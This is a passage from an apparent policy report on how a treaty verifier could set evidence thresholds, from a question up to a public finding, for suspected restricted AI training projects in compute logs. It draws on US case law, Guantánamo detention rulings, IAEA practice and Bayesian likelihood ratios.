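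An operator that has seen all of a verifier's evidence can fit its explanation to that evidence. The inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had done this in its July 1995 draft, adjusting its production figures to account for the missing media after they had published the quantity. To avoid this, a verifier could first tell the operator which jobs it is asking about and what it suspects, and ask for an explanation and the records that would confirm it. After checking those records, the verifier should show the operator the rest of its evidence, except where that would expose its sources, and attach the operator's reply to its findings before anyone decides how to respond.

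## How much evidence each response requires

After the operator replies, the verifier must still decide what to do based only on a probability. For the 60 jobs, that probability was 6.7%, or 1.7% after allowing for two overlapping indicators. Either figure is too low to justify accusing a government of breaking a treaty, but it may be enough to justify asking for more records. A *standard of proof* is how probable a conclusion must be before a given body may act on it, and courts generally set it higher for actions that would do more harm if the conclusion were wrong.

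### Legal standards and percentages

US courts use several standards of evidence. In 1978 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, asked the judges of his court what probability each of three standards represented. The table gives their answers and also lists two standards that govern the police.

| Standard | What it allows | Figures judges have given |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Police may stop someone briefly | None agreed |
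| Probable cause | Police may arrest or search | 10% to 90% |
| Balance of probabilities | A civil court may award damages | Just over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A court may commit someone to a psychiatric hospital | 60% to 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal court may convict | 76% to 95% |

*Probable Cause Pluralism* (Andrew Crespo, 2020) is the source of the range for probable cause, and it also cites a survey of 166 judges in which 50% was the most common answer. The US Supreme Court will not give a number and has written that nobody can state precisely what reasonable suspicion and probable cause mean. At one hearing, Justice Stevens asked a lawyer whether a 25% chance would be enough for probable cause, and the lawyer said it probably would.

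The Court has reason to be reluctant, because two judges who agree about a case may give it different probabilities, and the same probability can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. A 51% chance after a full inspection and a 51% chance after one unexamined tip would both meet the balance of probabilities, but a careful judge would ask why nobody had followed up on the tip.

A verifier applies one method to 10,000 job groups a month, so it can hardly avoid putting numbers on its evidence. Crespo distinguishes between two kinds of police evidence. When police rely on a profile or a sniffer dog, they apply the same test to many people, so a court can ask how often the test has been right. When they present a story built from many particular facts, there are no similar cases to count, and a judge has to assess whether the story is coherent. An automatic flag on a job group resembles the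 dog's alert, so the verifier should know how often its flags are right. The investigation that follows is more like the story, and any percentage attached to it is partly a judgement.

### Innocent acts taken together

US law has long accepted that several innocent acts can together justify a closer look. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all. They conferred after each trip, and a third man briefly joined them. The detective suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped all three, patted them down and found two guns. The Supreme Court upheld the search, reasoning that the acts together called for further investigation even though each might have been innocent.

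Lower courts did not apply this consistently. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a border patrol agent stopped a family's minivan on a remote road in southern Arizona. Smugglers used the road, and the van had appeared around the time agents changed shifts. The driver slowed down and stared stiffly ahead. The children in the back sat with their knees raised, as if their feet rested on something, and waved in an oddly mechanical way. The van contained more than 100 pounds of marijuana. An appeals court considered ten such observations, gave seven little or no weight, and decided that the rest were not enough to justify the stop. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that *Terry* rules out a "divide-and-conquer" analysis, in which a judge dismisses each fact because it has an innocent explanation.

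Courts still apply the rule. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, repeated it in a ruling on reasonable suspicion. The Supreme Court also restated it when it overturned a 2025 decision in which the District of Columbia's highest court held that an officer had lacked grounds for a stop.

The rule doesn't make every collection of innocent facts suspicious. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Valdes-Vega* (2013), a majority accepted a stop on a busy Californian motorway, but three judges dissented. The driver had gone faster than the traffic and changed lanes without signalling. He looked Hispanic, kept his eyes on the road, and drove a clean pickup truck with Mexican number plates. The dissenters thought these facts did not add up to suspicion, and one argued that the majority had ignored how they differed from the facts in *Arvizu*. Many innocent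 drivers fit the description, so each fact has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the product of several such ratios is still close to 1.

### The Guantánamo dispute

Police can correct a mistaken stop within minutes, but judges have used the same reasoning to decide whether men stayed in prison. In 2008 the Supreme Court allowed prisoners at the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay to challenge their detention in federal court. District judges generally required the government to show, on the balance of probabilities, that a prisoner had been part of al-Qaida, the Taliban or an allied force. Most of the evidence was in intelligence reports, which government lawyers asked judges to read as analysts would, as a mosaic in which no piece had to prove anything alone.

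Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered mosaic reasoning in *Ahmed v. Obama* (2009). The United States had held Alla Ali Bin Ali Ahmed since 2002, when he was a teenager. The case against him depended mainly on statements from four other current or former prisoners. One claimed only to have overheard conversations about Ahmed's travels, and another judge had already found that witness unreliable. Military doctors had diagnosed a second witness with a psychosis, and there was evidence that he had been tortured. Kessler accepted that mosaic reasoning might be well established among intelligence analysts, but said that evidence good enough for an analyst may not be good enough for a court. She wrote that a mosaic is only as persuasive as its tiles and the glue that joins them. She also held that a prisoner does not have to prove his innocence,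 so the government must still meet its burden of proof even if his story has gaps. She granted Ahmed's petition.

Three months later, she ordered the release of Mohammed Al-Adahi, a Yemeni security guard, on different evidence. Al-Adahi admitted most of the important facts. His sister had married a close associate of Osama bin Laden, and he had met bin Laden twice. He had stayed at a guesthouse that al-Qaida used for recruits, then spent seven to ten days at its training camp. Pakistani authorities captured him on a bus full of wounded fighters. Kessler considered these facts one at a time and found that the meetings could not prove membership and that neither the guesthouse nor the camp was sufficient in itself.

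In *Al-Adahi v. Obama* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed Kessler's decision. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that she had failed to appreciate conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another is true. He borrowed an example from the mathematician John Allen Paulos. Someone picked at random from a phone book is unlikely to weigh more than 250 pounds, but the chance is much higher if that person is over six feet four inches tall. Randolph wrote that Kessler had discarded each fact because it did not prove the whole case, then judged the next as if the previous one did not exist. She had also disregarded the government's evidence that Al-Adahi knew personal details about bin Laden's bodyguards, because Al-Adahi could have learned them in some other way. Randolph objected that she had never asked how likely that was.

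The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the facts were in doubt in *Ahmed* but mostly not in *Al-Adahi*. Kessler was right that a doubtful report loses most of its evidential weight, as Schum's formula for cascaded inference shows. Randolph was also right that an established fact keeps its likelihood ratio even if it proves nothing alone, and that several such ratios can multiply to a large number, as they did for the five indicators in the worked case.

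Conditional probability can also weaken a case, which Randolph did not mention. Anyone whose sister married a close associate of bin Laden would probably meet bin Laden at the wedding, whether or not he had joined al-Qaida. Once a court knows about the marriage, the first meeting therefore adds little. The private meeting several days later, the guesthouse and the camp are much harder to explain through the family. Counting the marriage and the first meeting as separate evidence would be the same error as counting two overlapping indicators in full.

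Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Kessler and several colleagues asked whether a prisoner had received and carried out orders, a test that the appeals court later rejected. According to Brookings' *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0*, a 2011 study of these cases, judges who used that test might tend to look for a single piece of evidence that showed an order, while judges who asked whether someone was in practice part of the enemy would consider all the evidence together. The common-instruction test for a prohibited AI project would probably have the same effect, because a verifier that requires an instruction will look for one decisive record and will seldom accept mosaic evidence.

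The appeals court then applied its approach to other cases. In *Salahi* (2010), Judge David Tatel wrote that a prisoner's brief contacts with al-Qaida members made his membership more likely but could not prove it. In *Uthman* (2011), Judge Brett Kavanaugh considered a man who had taken a route that recruits used, stayed at two al-Qaida guesthouses and ended up with al-Qaida members near the battlefield at Tora Bora. Kavanaugh wrote that the man could have been "a kind of Forrest Gump in the war against al Qaeda," but was far more likely to have belonged to it. Brookings expected the government to win far more often under this approach.

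*Latif v. Obama* (D.C. Circuit, 2011) concerned Adnan Latif, a Yemeni detainee at Guantánamo who said he had travelled to seek treatment for a head injury. The government conceded that its case depended on one intelligence report. The lower court had found the report too unreliable, partly because it contained factual errors and nothing corroborated it. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, writing for the majority, held that courts should presume that an official report accurately records what a source said, but not that the source told the truth. She also held that the lower court had explained away contradictions in Latif's story one at a time and ignored other evidence, including his route through Pakistan. The majority sent the case back for reconsideration. Latif died at Guantánamo in September 2012.

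Tatel, who had written the ruling in *Salahi*, dissented. He accepted that courts should combine evidence but objected to giving weak evidence more weight than it deserved. Courts can presume that a tax receipt or a court record is accurate, he argued, because they know that the process behind it is reliable. This report came from a secret wartime process and had passed through interpreters, who could have introduced errors. He also questioned the evidence about Latif's movements. If the police note that a driver left Miami on the main interstate, "a known drug route", they learn almost nothing, because thousands of innocent people take it. They would learn more if the driver had taken a lonely country road. He thought that the government had to show which kind of road Latif had taken. One city on Latif's way to the border had more than 160,000 residents, which suggests a busy road.

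These cases left open whether a judge should count a fact that is not itself proven to the required standard. Brookings noted that the appeals court had so far combined only facts that the lower courts had accepted, but that the appeals court had also written that two pieces of evidence, each unreliable alone, might corroborate each other. The question was before the court in *Almerfedi* when the Brookings study appeared in May 2011. The government won that case in June, but by Tatel's account, the court relied on facts that the prisoner had conceded or the lower court had found.

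Probability theory implies that an unproven fact should count, but for less. Suppose an indicator appears in 60% of restricted projects and 10% of innocent groups, a likelihood ratio of 6. The verifier has only a poor source, who reports the indicator 80% of the time when it is present and 40% of the time when it is not. By Schum's formula, the report has a ratio of 0.64 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.5. If the group is innocent, the indicator is present in only 18% of cases where the source reports it, so a court would call it unproven. Five such reports about independent indicators have a combined ratio of about 6.5, roughly as much as one proven indicator. Discarding them would lose that evidence, but treating all five as proven would be a far worse mistake, because it would give a ratio of 7,776.

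### Records that are certain and meanings that are not

A signed job record can be intact and still carry a misleading label, so the doubt about a job log is mostly about what its records mean. Both Guantánamo rulings made a similar distinction. Kessler presumed that the government's documents were authentic, but not that their contents were accurate. Brown also presumed that the official had accurately recorded what the source said, but not that it was true.

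Tatel's objection suggests that some fields in a record deserve more trust than others. Software records the start time, the chips and the hash of the data, and the verifier can test that software. The verifier does not have that assurance for the submitter's stated purpose, or for an AI model's summary of what an agent did during a long session. The summary resembles the intelligence report in *Latif*, because it describes someone else's account and may have omitted or changed something.

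Kessler's glue corresponds to the links between jobs. If the verifier measured its ratios on groups formed by its own linking method, they already account for that method's mistakes. If it measured them on perfectly sorted groups, it has to adjust for linking mistakes separately. For example, if there is an 80% chance that the 60 jobs belong together, and no project if they don't, the probability of a project falls from 6.7% to 5.4%.

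The verifier can tell a main road from a country road more easily than Tatel's colleagues could, because it can count the traffic. Using a data-loading library that 6,000 jobs use is like taking the interstate. Running an unreleased code branch under unrelated labels is more like taking the country road, if the operator's other teams rarely do the same. The verifier should publish or at least record these counts, because an operator can challenge a count more easily than an impression.

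Randolph's complaint about possible explanations applies to both the operator and the verifier. Neither settles a case just by showing that the jobs could have served the purpose it claims.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

A verifier can derive a threshold for each response from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a group is a restricted project, C the cost of acting against an innocent group, and M the cost of missing a restricted project. If the verifier acts, its average loss from mistakes is (1 − p)C. If it does nothing, its average loss is pM. It should act when doing nothing would cost more:

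pM > (1 − p)C

Rearranging this gives:

p > C ÷ (C + M)

Suppose that inspecting an innocent team is one fiftieth as bad as missing a project. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2%. The 6.7% estimate justifies an inspection, and the 1.7% estimate does not. So the decision in the worked case depends on whether the verifier allowed for the overlap between two indicators.

Crespo quotes a similar formula for police searches, which a legal scholar adapted from Judge Learned Hand. It justifies a search if the probability of success multiplied by the social benefit exceeds the social cost. It also counts the cost of searching the guilty, which makes almost no difference at such low probabilities. Both formulas assume that an inspection will find whatever is there. If inspections found only half of restricted projects, the verifier would need a probability of about 4%, which 6.7% still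 exceeds.

The figure of one fiftieth is a political judgement. Lowering it to one hundredth would cut the threshold to 1%, and both estimates would justify an inspection, while raising it to one tenth would lift the threshold to 9%, and neither would. The governments in an agreement would probably disagree about the figure, since each would want inspections to be easy abroad and rare at home. They should therefore set it before any case arises, for the same reason that the verifier should describe a prohibited project before searching for one.

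A low threshold also means that most inspections will find nothing wrong, about 14 out of 15 at a threshold of 6.7%. An operator may tolerate that if everyone understands that an inspection is not an accusation.

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the combined likelihood ratio must reach about 10,000 for a probability of 50%, 190,000 for 95% and 990,000 for 99%. The five indicators have a combined ratio of 720, or 173 after the correction for overlap. The uncorrected ratio is 14 times too small for a probability of 50% and about 260 times too small for 95%.

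### What an independent tip adds

The verifier can make up some of that shortfall by starting from a higher probability. If a whistleblower's tip raises the probability that this group is running a restricted project to 1 in 100 before anyone looks at the log, the odds start at 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9,999. The same five indicators then raise the probability to about 88%, or to 64% with the ratio of 173.

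The tip has that effect only if it narrows the search. In the worked case, a tip that the operator is running one restricted project would hardly help, because the base rate already assumes about one a month among 10,000 groups. A tip that the project is in a department with 100 groups would raise the starting probability to 1 in 100, if the verifier were sure the tip was true. If half of such tips were false, the starting probability would be about 1 in 200, and the final figures would fall to 78% and 46%.

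The tip also has to be independent of the log. A colleague who became suspicious after noticing the deleted checkpoints would be reporting an indicator the verifier has already counted. A competitor who knew the verifier's description could invent a tip to match it.

US courts have similar worries about anonymous tips, and Crespo compares two Supreme Court cases that show what corroboration requires. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a young man in a plaid shirt there, searched him and found a gun. The Court rejected the search because the officers had confirmed only innocent details before the search. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), an anonymous letter accused a couple of dealing drugs. Before any search, police saw the husband fly one way to a place known as a source of drugs and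 almost immediately start a drive home of at least 22 hours in a car with false plates. The Court upheld the search because the letter added to facts that were already suspicious.

A verifier that receives a tip about four accounts learns little by confirming that those accounts run benchmarks. It learns more by confirming a prediction in the tip about something an ordinary benchmarking team would be unlikely to do. Crespo also suggests that courts require a recording when a tip is the only evidence, so that police cannot invent the caller. A verifier could similarly give a neutral party the hash of each tip on the day the tip arrives, before opening the log.

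### A ladder of responses

The verifier can respond in steps, each more burdensome to an innocent operator than the last. The cost ratios in the table are judgements for the worked case, and the other columns follow from them. The last column also relies on Ville's inequality, which limits how often innocent groups reach a high likelihood ratio, and assumes the verifier has calculated the likelihood ratios correctly.

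| Response | Cost of a mistake, relative to a miss | Probability needed | Combined ratio needed | Most innocent groups that would qualify in an average month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Records request | 1/200 | 0.5% | 50 | 200 |
| Inspection | 1/50 | 2% | 200 | 50 |
| Suspension | Equal | 50% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Public finding | 19 times | 95% | 190,000 | 0.05 |

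Answering a question, such as what a code branch is for, might take an engineer an hour. The verifier should also send an instruction to stop deleting files from the group, because the question itself warns a violator. If the number of questions came near the maximum in the table, the verifier could raise the evidence threshold for asking them without losing much.

A records request exposes trade secrets, but only those in one group of jobs. In the worked case, the corrected probability of 1.7% would justify a request for the code and outputs of the 60 jobs, but not an inspection.

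An inspection takes up staff time and lets outsiders see work in progress. US courts might find 2% far too low for a search. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), border police stopped a car because its occupants looked Mexican. The Supreme Court cited figures showing that 8.5% to 20.4% of people of Mexican origin in the border states were registered as aliens, and it ruled the stop unconstitutional. But as Crespo points out, the Court has accepted a lower standard for building inspectors, who intrude less and protect the public from serious hazards. A treaty inspection is closer to a building inspection, because the operator's government has agreed to it in advance and the inspectors are not trying to imprison anyone. IAEA inspectors routinely visit declared nuclear plants without suspecting anyone.

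Suspension would stop the group's jobs, but not the operator's other work, while the inquiry continued. Delaying an innocent hardware migration for a month might do about as much harm as letting a restricted project run for another month, which gives a threshold of 50%, the balance of probabilities. If the verifier believed the project was close to a dangerous result, letting it continue would do more harm, so the threshold would be lower.

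A public finding is hard to take back. If it is wrong, it could bring sanctions on an innocent country, drive a government out of the agreement and damage the verifier's credibility in every later case. Waiting does much less harm, because the suspension has already stopped the work. At each step, the harm from a miss is the extra harm of staying at the step below instead of taking that step, which is fairly small for a public finding. Someone who feared retaliation between nuclear powers might set the threshold at 99%.

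Each step can supply the evidence for the next. If an inspection were as accurate as the blind review described earlier, a positive report would raise the probability of a prohibited project from 6.7% to about 54%, enough for suspension. A negative report would lower it to about 1.5%, and the verifier could end the inspection and ask only for any records still missing.

The people who gather the evidence should not also decide on the last step. At the IAEA, inspectors report what they find, and a board of governors from member states decides whether a country has failed to comply.

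### Whether indirect evidence can support a public accusation

International courts have held states responsible without direct proof. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines or that Albania had known about them. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible. It inferred that Albania must have known, because Albania watched the strait closely and its lookouts could have seen anyone laying mines. The court reasoned that a state that cannot collect evidence on another's territory may rely more freely on indirect proof, especially linked facts that lead to one conclusion, provided the inference leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

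The IAEA made a finding of this kind in December 2015, in its final assessment of whether Iran had once worked on a nuclear weapon. It relied on documents, interviews, site visits and intelligence from more than ten governments. Several of the activities had other possible uses. For example, Iran had developed a type of detonator suited to a nuclear device, which the agency acknowledged also has civilian and conventional military uses. The agency still assessed that a range of activities relevant to a nuclear device had formed a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and that some had continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it had no credible signs of any after 2009. It did not state its confidence as a percentage. Its board closed the inquiry two weeks later, so no government had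 to decide whether this evidence would have justified a punishment.

Some of the intelligence remained secret, and Iran had long dismissed important documents as forgeries. A secret accusation is hard to answer, and other governments cannot check it. The Guantánamo cases had the same weakness. Randolph described a classified item as among the most damaging evidence against Al-Adahi, and the government blacked out whole pages of the published opinions in *Latif*.

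A verifier could still use secret evidence on the lower steps of the ladder, where it only has to show inspectors where to look. For a public finding, it should leave out anything the operator has had no chance to challenge. In the worked case, this would exclude a secret tip, and the probability would fall from 88% back to 6.7%. But if inspectors followed the tip and found a file of code that implemented a banned method, the verifier could use the file. With the ratio of 500 from the earlier example, the log and the file together would give about 97% without the tip. With the ratio corrected for overlap, they would give about 90%, and the verifier would have to keep investigating before publishing anything.

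A separate objection concerns statistical evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated it in 1977 with a rodeo at which only 499 of 1,000 spectators have paid. A spectator chosen at random has a 50.1% chance of having got in free, but few people think a court should order him to pay. Even if 990 had got in free, an order against a random spectator would still seem unfair to the ten who had paid.

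David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered one explanation in 2012. If a court would order a spectator to pay whether or not he had bought a ticket, he would have no reason to buy one. An operator would be in the same position if the verifier treated the operator's nationality or its industry's reputation as evidence, because obeying the agreement would not protect it from being found in violation.

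Most of the evidence in a job log differs because it depends on what the operator did. A team that never hid a code branch under unrelated labels would not show that indicator. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence with a causal connection to the act in question. Job records can meet that requirement, since a restricted project would cause the records that point to it. The base rate has no such connection, but in the worked case it protects the operator by keeping the probability down to 6.7%.

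Testimony about one person is not always better than a calculation. Kessler gave little or no weight to the witnesses in *Ahmed*, although they spoke about a particular man. A log-based case has a different weakness, because its ratios come from other groups and may not fit the accused group. The verifier should therefore support a public finding with at least one piece of evidence specific to the project, such as the code for the banned method, a model trained with it or an instruction to develop it. It should publish that evidence with the ratios and the operator's reply, so that other governments can repeat the calculation with their own base rate.
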